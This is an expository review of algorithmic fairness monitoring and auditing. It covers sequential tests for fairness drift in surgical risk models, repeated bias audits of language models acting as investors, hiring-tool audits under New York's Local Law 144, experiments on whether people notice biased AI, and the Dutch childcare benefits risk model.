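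Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. The ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms unless they were corrected, and the corrected versions were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also works when the data or the model changes, but it may miss a gap that opens for a few months and then closes.

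Monitoring many groups takes more evidence. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the gambler needs $400 instead of $20, which roughly doubles the wait. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) combines the evidence from all groups, so the alarm comes sooner than with the correction if many groups have a problem, and about as fast if only a few do. But the proof assumes that each group's data keep the same distribution throughout, which is not the case under fairness drift.

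CUSUM can also monitor a fairness gap, but its threshold needs careful tuning. In tests on synthetic patients, Roy and colleagues' monitor caught 40 of 48 growing gaps and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three simulated populations, and seven of the eight misses came from a different one. A threshold that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another. These tests were easier than monitoring surgical deaths, since 17% to 38% of the synthetic patients had the outcome and about 30% belonged to the disadvantaged group.

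A CUSUM monitor can miss small or brief breaches of a limit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied CUSUM with a limit of 0.1 to 21 simulated cases. In one, the gap grew from 0.01 to a peak of about 0.13, but the accumulated excess over the limit stayed too small to trigger an alarm.

For some systems, the main obstacle is the wait until outcomes are known. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) used a fairness monitor to replay 2013–2014 data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Because its predictions cover two years, a high-risk rating counts as a false positive only after two years without a new offence. Once those outcomes started to arrive, the monitor showed in less than a month that Black defendants had a much higher false positive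 rate than white defendants. The VA's outcomes are known after 30 days, so the long wait there comes from the small number of deaths.

### Which gap should set off the alarm

One objection to fairness alarms is that fairness metrics conflict. In the VA's original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men shrank over the years while the accuracy gap grew, so alarms on the two metrics would have given opposite impressions of the model's fairness.

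Watson and colleagues give another example, based on a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return. Within three years, it returned in 13.1% of non-white patients and 9.5% of white patients. If the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, alarms on those metrics would not fire. But its positive predictive value would then be 16.7% for non-white patients and 12.2% for white patients. Among patients classified as low-risk, the cancer would return in 3.5% of non-white patients and 2.5% of white patients. For both of these metrics, the ratio between the groups falls outside the margin of 0.8 to 1.25, so alarms on them would fire.

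Somebody does have to choose a fairness metric, which *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls a policy choice. But relying only on an overall alarm is also a choice, and it favours the hospital's largest group. The overall alarm in the VA study tracked calibration and gave every operation the same weight, so it mostly measured how well the model worked for men.

The choice of fairness metric depends partly on how a score is used. Roy and colleagues suggest comparing the share of missed cases across patient groups for sepsis alerts, where a delay can kill, and for readmission scores used to decide who gets extra support. They recommend calibration within each group for a mortality score that doctors read as a probability when they discuss care with families. Surgeons use the American College of Surgeons' calculator similarly, and patients see the number before deciding on an operation.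 Calibration is therefore probably the most suitable metric for models like those in the VA study. A hospital could also monitor several metrics, but it would need to set stricter thresholds or accept more false alarms.

As in the lending example, it also matters whether the alarm tracks the gap between groups or one group's results. Updating the VA's pneumonia model improved calibration more for men than for women. An alarm on the gap could therefore have gone off because men's predictions had improved, while an alarm on women's calibration would not have gone off.

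## Repeated bias audits of hiring and investment models

The surgical risk models changed only when the researchers updated them. When a company rents a language model, however, the provider can alter or retire it. The company usually checks for bias with an audit, a planned examination that describes the model on the day of the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months to see how long the result stayed true.

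### One pitch from 216 founders

Facchini had language models act as a venture capital fund. Each prompt contained a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, and the model decided whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. The profile gave only a name, matching pronouns and a university. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the amount invested had to come from those details.

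The names signalled two genders and six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma), with three names for each combination. Half of the profiles listed an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua), and the other half listed the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per pitch. Every name appeared with all six universities, so the effect of an elite university was measured by comparing profiles with the same name. The effects of gender and origin are less certain because they were measured by comparing different names, with only six names per origin.

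The first two rounds took place on 14 September 2025 and 14 September 2026. The third, on 18 and 19 October 2026, added pitches from five other industries and brought the total to 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

Facchini reports each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, a d of 0.47. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen founder from an elite university would get more than a randomly chosen founder from the other group 63% of the time.

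In all 16 runs of the original pitch, founders with elite degrees got more money than those without (d between 0.17 and 0.88), and women got more than men (d between 0.07 and 0.54). Across the six pitches, the elite premium was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not call the premium unfair, since an investor might have reasons to value an elite degree. The premium suited the study because it was large and common enough to track.

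### The same model name a year later

Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts. The table gives Cohen's d for five of the nine effects in the audit.

| Effect in GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
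| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Taken together, the nine effects differed between the first two rounds (p = 0.005), but it is harder to say which of them changed. Asking about the same French name 25 times shows only how the model treats that name. When Facchini treated the 36 names as the sample and corrected for nine tests, no single change was significant. The elite premium moved by 0.10 in a year and by only 0.01 in the next five weeks, so the first change was probably more than ordinary variation, though one repeat is a weak measure of that variation.

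The cause is also unknown. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. The 2025 responses do not identify the model that produced them, so Facchini cannot rule out that OpenAI replaced the model without announcing it. The two audits show only that the change happened within a 12-month period.

GPT-4.1 mostly became less biased, so the old audit overstated the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 became more biased. Its average elite premium almost doubled in five weeks, from about €37,000 to €71,000, a change that passed the stricter test, although the model's name and the version label in its responses stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved over the same five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also drifted from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single run, so an auditor could easily mistake its instability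 for a lasting change.

### Successor models and notice periods

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to the successor, which nobody has audited for them. The nine effects, taken together, differed between the old and new models in all four pairs. For three pairs, the two measurements were a year apart, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new model from any effect of time.

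The clearest change was in DeepSeek's models. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. But the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, and the elite advantage averaged over all founders, including those who received nothing, rose from €31,421 to €75,055. An auditor who looked only at the amounts paid out would have reported a two-thirds fall in bias.

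Facchini also compared the notice that providers promise before they withdraw a standard model with what happened to the models in the study.

| Provider | Promised notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which closes on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 is still in service |
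| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Documents give only a removal date for DeepSeek V3.1 |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The providers can edit the documentation that contains all these promises, and none of their standard contracts guarantees a stable model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in its changelog. A fund that did not read the changelog could have kept citing an audit of a model it no longer used.

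### Hiring tools that pass when jobs are pooled

An audit can also mislead on the day it is done. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, uses data on 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The company's models recommend some applicants, and employers usually reject the rest. The data cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

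US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get the impact ratio, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests "adverse impact". With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's data in the same way and found nothing that called for scrutiny.

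Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for the number of positions tested. They found it against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions, and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883. Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

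Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem too, as the results for Black applicants show.

| Occupation | Aggregate impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 3.1% |
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 25.0% |
| All positions | 0.84 | 772 | 10.6% |

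(The paper's aggregate ratios appear to be averages over positions, which would explain why the last one is 0.84 and not 0.90.)

Pooling can hide a gap in two ways. In the first, which Bana describes in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, a model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced. The second requires no favourable treatment anywhere, only that the groups apply to different employers, as in this invented example.

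| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer 2 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.00 |

Group B does worse at both employers but looks favoured in the pooled data, because most of its members applied to the employer with the higher acceptance rate. Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist at any single employer.

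Testing each position separately means that each test covers fewer people. The analysis included only positions with at least 30 applicants whose race was recorded, which left out about half of the positions. About 60% of applicants did not give their race. The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and it has no data on how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer but does not prove that it broke the law.

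The study also measured repeated rejection of the same person, a harm that impact ratios don't capture. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The figure would have been about 3% if each model had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data. People rejected by one pymetrics model are evidently more likely to be rejected by another, whatever group they belong to.

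### New York City's audit law

New York City made the impact ratio a legal requirement through *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), which it has enforced since 5 July 2023. The law forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Under the accompanying rules, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this definition.

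The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

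Comparing median scores can be misleading, because an employer may interview only the few highest scorers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that a model gave its top score to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to white applicants. When the cut-off was one point lower, white applicants met it more often, and when it was two points lower, the groups were nearly equal. The sample was too small for precise estimates, but the example shows that changing the cut-off can change which group appears to be at a disadvantage.

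The city also lets vendors supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge the data. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report each position separately. Missing data can also change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool selected ten of them, the true ratio would be 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues found that such gaps could often push a tool below 0.8. Auditors are also allowed to leave out certain time periods if they disclose this, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

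#### Compliance and enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for published audits and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. The companies without published audits may have broken the law, or they may have decided that it did not apply to them. An earlier research team, which had found only 13 audit reports, called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Some employers and auditors also replaced each audit with the next one, which erased the record needed to see whether a tool had changed.

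The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). The agency had received two complaints in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know about. The Comptroller also said that the agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI (statement reposted by 100percentbronx, 2025).

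The law remained in force in 2026, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, and the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the agency had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a research division, and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not change what auditors have to calculate. Illinois has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and required employers to give notice of its use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

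### Yearly audits and audits after a change

The best argument for audits is that rejected applicants can rarely detect bias themselves, so a regulator learns little from complaints. Human screening can be biased too. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment with fictitious applications that found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided automated tools because of Local Law 144. The law did not require anyone to measure these employers' bias if they sorted applications by hand instead.

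A yearly audit works well for a bias that is large, lasting and part of the calculation. Any one of Facchini's 16 runs would have revealed the elite premium, and the direction of that result would still have been correct a year later. Facchini therefore suggests auditing many models of the same kind, because a bias they share outlasts each of them. But the premium for French names did not last even within one model, so an auditor cannot assume that every bias is shared or stable.

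A measurement of a bias's size can become outdated much sooner. If a model is equally likely to change on any day, a yearly audit will find the change after six months on average. If New York's calculation applied to universities, the impact ratio for founders without an elite degree would have been 0.89 with DeepSeek's old model and 0.63 with its successor. An employer that switched from the old model to the new one the day after a similar audit might publish the 0.89 for almost a year.

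Facchini proposes that a deprecation notice, a redirect or a new version label should trigger a new audit. This would have caught the DeepSeek switch before a customer relied on the new model. Three months' notice is probably enough time for such an audit, though three days is too short. But nobody announced the changes in GPT-4.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, so an audit triggered by announcements would have missed both. Hourly checks of token probabilities could trigger audits for some unannounced changes, if the provider reveals those probabilities.

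A company can also rerun a fixed set of paired prompts every month. With 5,400 calls per run, Facchini could reliably detect a change of about 0.10 in the elite premium between two runs of GPT-4.1, if the sample size is counted in calls rather than names. Detecting a change of 0.20 would take about a quarter as many calls. The company should run the test several times at the start to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Otherwise, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol will set off false alarms.

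Paired prompts and audits of real applicants detect different problems, so neither can replace the other. The pymetrics games contain no names to swap, so only real applicants' results could reveal the games' effect. Those results also change when different people apply, even if the model stays the same, which is a reason to keep scheduled audits alongside triggered ones. New York's ratios, however, cannot separate the effect of a name from differences in applicants' qualifications. Neither method would show that a tool predicts the wrong quantity, as the health-care risk score did.

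Most objections to relying on audits are therefore objections to treating one as a certificate. A New York audit shows that someone calculated certain ratios from certain data, possibly pooled from other employers, at some time in the past year. It would be more useful if it listed results by position, stated the exact model version and remained online after the next one appeared. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive to keep old audits available. A regulator could then compare two years of results for the same tool without depending on the employer to have kept the first year's audit.

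## Experiments on whether people notice a biased system

Recruiters, bank staff and ordinary users deal with AI systems every day, so they could notice bias long before the next audit. Researchers have tested whether they do, often using deliberately biased systems.

### Happy white faces and sad Black faces

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three online experiments with 769 people. The researchers built 12 versions of a prototype that recognises facial expressions and showed participants the photographs used to train it. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. The second tested training sets that left out a group, for example with only white faces for both emotions. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and five training sets: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only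 white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that in each of its three experiments, most participants noticed no bias, but it gives no percentage. Most became suspicious only when they saw the system make more mistakes with Black faces. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

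Participants who reported no bias may have overlooked the pattern, or they may have seen it without realising that the system would learn it. A clearer display would help those who overlooked it, but the others would need an explanation of how training works. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare a skewed set with a balanced one. However, seeing the training data at all made the test easier than real use, because users of real products rarely see any.

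### What one person can see

Most people see single decisions, which rarely reveal bias. To reliably detect the 5.8-point gap between white and Black applicants in pymetrics's hiring recommendations, a recruiter would have to compare about 1,150 applicants from each group. In a survey reported in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 89% of respondents knew that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm that they had encountered it themselves, and 37% were unsure.

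People are much better at noticing bias when someone has combined the outputs for them. *GLEaN* (2026) tested portraits that summarise the output of an image generator. Participants detected substantial bias in the portraits, and afterwards trusted AI less and were less inclined to believe that it treats groups equally.

Chen, Jang and Sundar found that people judge a system's fairness by how well it works and largely ignore the training data. Judging by performance is reasonable if people see results for every group, but an overall impression can mislead them. If a system reads 95% of white faces and 70% of Black faces correctly, and 80% of the faces a user sees are white, the user will see it get 90% of faces right.

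A white user who tries this system on family photographs would see even fewer errors and have little reason to look further, while a Black user would see errors much sooner. But belonging to the group that a system serves badly only partly helps a person notice the bias, since the Black participants in the experiment reacted mainly to an unflattering portrayal of their group. A group's absence from the training data can do just as much damage and is harder to see.

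### Asking a crowd

Many people together might notice bias that individuals miss. In *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025) showed students and colleagues unlabelled plots of red and blue dots, presented as a game of "Spot the Difference". The dots represented men's and women's salaries, divided into four categories by age and experience. Participants often flagged the plot for older, experienced workers, the only category in which men's and women's pay differed significantly (p = 0.036).

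Tupakula and Shamsuddin conclude that people can reliably perceive such disparities, but they report neither the number of participants nor how often their answers were right, so their pilot gives no usable figure for a crowd's accuracy. With four tests at the 5% level, chance alone produces at least one significant result 19% of the time. The eight figures listed as average salaries reappear in another table as prediction errors, so at least one table must be wrong. Participants saw more differences when the question mentioned a difference than when it asked about similarity. The method also doesn't help when demographic data is missing, because somebody has to know who belongs to which group to colour the dots.

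A much larger study, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested which biases people consider important. The researchers had a language model play characters of different races, gender identities and political views in everyday situations, and collected cases where the groups behaved differently. In one case, female characters were more likely than male characters to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. Then 500 American adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of these cases, each time picking the one they thought more urgently needed a review for bias.

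On repeated comparisons, participants agreed only 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two people would agree that often if 62% of the population favoured one case and 38% the other. In that case, one person's choice would be weak evidence, but the majority in a panel of 100 would favour the more popular case about 99% of the time. The participants' combined choices did show a pattern, as 70 of the 306 cases had clearly high or low priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices.

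A consistent crowd can still be wrong, however. Some participants dismissed a difference because it matched what they already believed about a group. One objected that the siren case made women look scared, while another thought the behaviour fitted women. Cases about gender identity got the lowest priority, even some in which every non-binary character had made the same choice. The researchers had told everyone that the differences were statistically significant, so participants only had to judge whether they were a problem. Participants often saw no problem when a difference matched a stereotype they found believable.

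### Automation bias

People who review a system's recommendations are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

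While that experiment concerned errors, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) directly tested bias against a group. Its 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations. Each screen showed CVs from two white men, two equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one unqualified applicant. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five. Those who avoided the unqualified applicant therefore had to favour one group, and the table shows how often they chose both white candidates.

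| Simulated AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white candidate and one other | 49% | 54% |
| Always the white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly the other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Never the white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Even participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the AI favoured only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose both white candidates than without AI. Those who considered the recommendations unimportant mostly resisted an extreme bias that fitted racial stereotypes about status, but not one that contradicted those stereotypes, possibly because they recognised only the familiar kind of bias.

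The two experiments measure different things. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion ignores evidence in the image. Wilson's participants had no such evidence, because the four candidates were equally good, so for any single job, following the AI was a harmless way to break a tie. They also had little chance to discover the bias, because each participant saw the most extreme recommendations only once. A fair tool that picked two of the four candidates at random would pick both white ones a sixth of the time. The chance of it doing so on three screens in a row would be one in 216. Wilson's experiment therefore shows how easily reviewers accept biased recommendations, but not whether a recruiter who used the same tool for a month would notice the bias.

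### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the act's explicit mention of automation bias. But making reviewers aware of a problem may not be enough.

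In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans, and a third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the biased model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

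The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory models equally. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory model favoured men. With the fair model, the gender preference disappeared but bias by nationality remained. The experiment did not ask the professionals to detect bias.

However, participants chose the applicant whom the model rated clearly higher only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. The difference from Wilson's 90% is probably due to the task, since these applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose. Even weak influence can reverse a small preference if it always pushes in the same direction, so a reviewer can reject many recommendations and still pass on the bias.

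In interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes. Training may help a little. In Wilson's experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13 points more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

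A reviewer is still useful for correcting individual mistakes and taking responsibility, but reviewers need to know where to look to find bias. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks hiring decisions by how strongly bias seems to have affected each one. The top-ranked 5% of decisions included 55% of the harmed applicants, while a random 5% included about 6%. If 200 of 10,000 applicants were harmed, a reviewer who read 500 files would see 110 of them with the ranking and about 12 without it.

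Rules that exempt a system because a person makes the final decision are harder to defend. Under New York's audit law, for example, an employer may conclude that its tool is exempt because recruiters formally make every choice, even though the tool could be determining most outcomes.

### Harms that users found first

Groups of users have nevertheless found harms that developers missed. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and pointed out that they mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, sad, lonely and inactive. In 2021 Twitter invited users to look for bias in the software that cropped their pictures. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) says that users often find biases in image generators that expert auditors miss.

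These users had advantages over the participants in the experiment with happy and sad faces. They knew that they were looking for harm, and they could produce as many outputs as they liked. Deng and colleagues first watched 11 people test an image generator and interviewed seven developers, then built a tool for such audits. In a three-week trial, 45 users tested the image generator Stable Diffusion with it. Their work suggests several conditions for success:

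- **Users can compare outputs.** One person asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in how the generator pairs people with objects, and repeated the request with "in the U.S." and "in Africa". All 11 people in the first study found side-by-side comparison helpful.
- **They know the subject.** People noticed more when they tested places they had lived in, or familiar jobs and hobbies. But all except one needed a prompt before they drew on their own experience.
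- **Someone combines the reports and acts on them.** The tool has users explain each harm in a structured report that others can discuss and check. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can reveal a harm, but that developers can act on them only after somebody has aggregated them.

For user audits, recruiting people who know the affected group matters more than recruiting many people. Developers often use crowdwork platforms for these audits, but *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) warns that this may not be the most productive approach. If few people in a large crowd know the affected group, the crowd could rank that group's problems last, as in the study by Alexander and colleagues.

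The ten industry practitioners who reviewed the trial's results found them useful. But studies of this kind record only the harms that users find, so nobody can calculate the sensitivity of a user-led audit. These studies show that users can add to expert testing, but not that users can replace it.

### From experiments to real decisions

Experiments may exaggerate automation bias among people who know their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Dratsch's radiologists are a partial exception, but almost a third of the later suggestions they received were wrong. A product that made fewer errors would mislead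 doctors less often, though they might also trust it more and find each error harder to catch.

Some field evidence is more encouraging. On a real recruitment platform, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. In a medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. The doctors were therefore probably not copying the assessment, but the comparison does not show what they would do if the chatbot were wrong.

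The experiments probably overestimate how likely people are to notice bias in decisions about themselves. Someone refused a job or a loan has a stronger motive to look for bias than a paid participant. But participants know they are dealing with an AI system, while people affected by a decision may not know that an automated system is involved, as the European Data Protection Supervisor points out (EDPS (2025)). They also have fewer ways to test the system. The user audits worked because users could ask an image generator for the same picture with one word changed, but a loan applicant can't easily reapply under another name.

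When a chatbot adapts its advice to what it knows about each user, it is harder for users to compare their advice with what others get. A woman who gets cautious career advice, for example, cannot tell whether a man with the same history would have got bolder advice. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that current audits can miss harms from personalisation because they do not examine how each person uses the system.

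## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

From 2013, a computer model scored applications for Dutch childcare benefit, and it gave applicants a higher risk score if they lacked Dutch citizenship. The benefits office knew this throughout, but the parents who applied did not. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), established it publicly only in July 2020.

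### What the model did

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. About 583,000 households receive this benefit. The benefits office, a division of the tax service, pays in advance and settles the final amount later, which gets money to parents quickly but allows mistakes and fraud. Political pressure to fight fraud rose from 2011, and increased further after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

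In 2013 the office began using a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to check:

1. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The training produced a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre.
3. Each month the software gave every new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1.
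4. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. The software approved low-scoring ones automatically.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The two answers were nine points apart on the May 2018 scorecard. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. It did not use second nationalities, although press reports often describe dual nationality as the risk factor. The office did store second nationalities and retrieved them in separate searches for organised fraud.

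According to the tax service, the citizenship indicator was in the model from 2013, but the records go back only to March 2016 because nobody documented the earlier training. The tax service removed the indicator in October 2018, 21 months before the regulator's report, because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The service had not recognised that the indicator was discriminatory.

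Foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully are entitled to the benefit, but the indicator gave the same points to a German registered in a Dutch town, who qualifies, and to someone without a valid residence permit, who doesn't. An indicator of lawful residence would have been more accurate and less intrusive, so the regulator concluded that using nationality was unlawful. It also found discrimination by nationality, but did not find discrimination by race. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) does call the model racial profiling, because it considers nationality part of ethnicity. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because the office used only nationality to set this indicator.

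### Harm from the model and harm from the repayment rules

The direct effects of a high score were that the office could hold back the payment and usually asked the parent for documents. The repayment rules and officials' decisions later ruined families.

According to Amnesty International, the office reclaimed the entire benefit if a signature was missing or a parent hadn't paid her full personal contribution. Suppose a parent on a low income has childcare costs of €10,000. She receives €9,600 and pays only €300 of the remaining €400. Under this "all-or-nothing" approach, she has to return the full €9,600. If the office had reclaimed only the benefit for the unpaid €100, she would owe €96. A high-income family with the same childcare costs would have received about €3,300, so the same mistake cost poorer families nearly three times as much.

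Officials could also label a parent a fraudster, even for a small error. If such a parent owed more than €3,000, the office assumed without checking that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and refused to let her repay in instalments. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or broke up.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch lower house, blames all three branches of the state. Parliament and the government had passed a law without a hardship clause, and the tax service applied it as a mass process. The administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, although the law did not require it.

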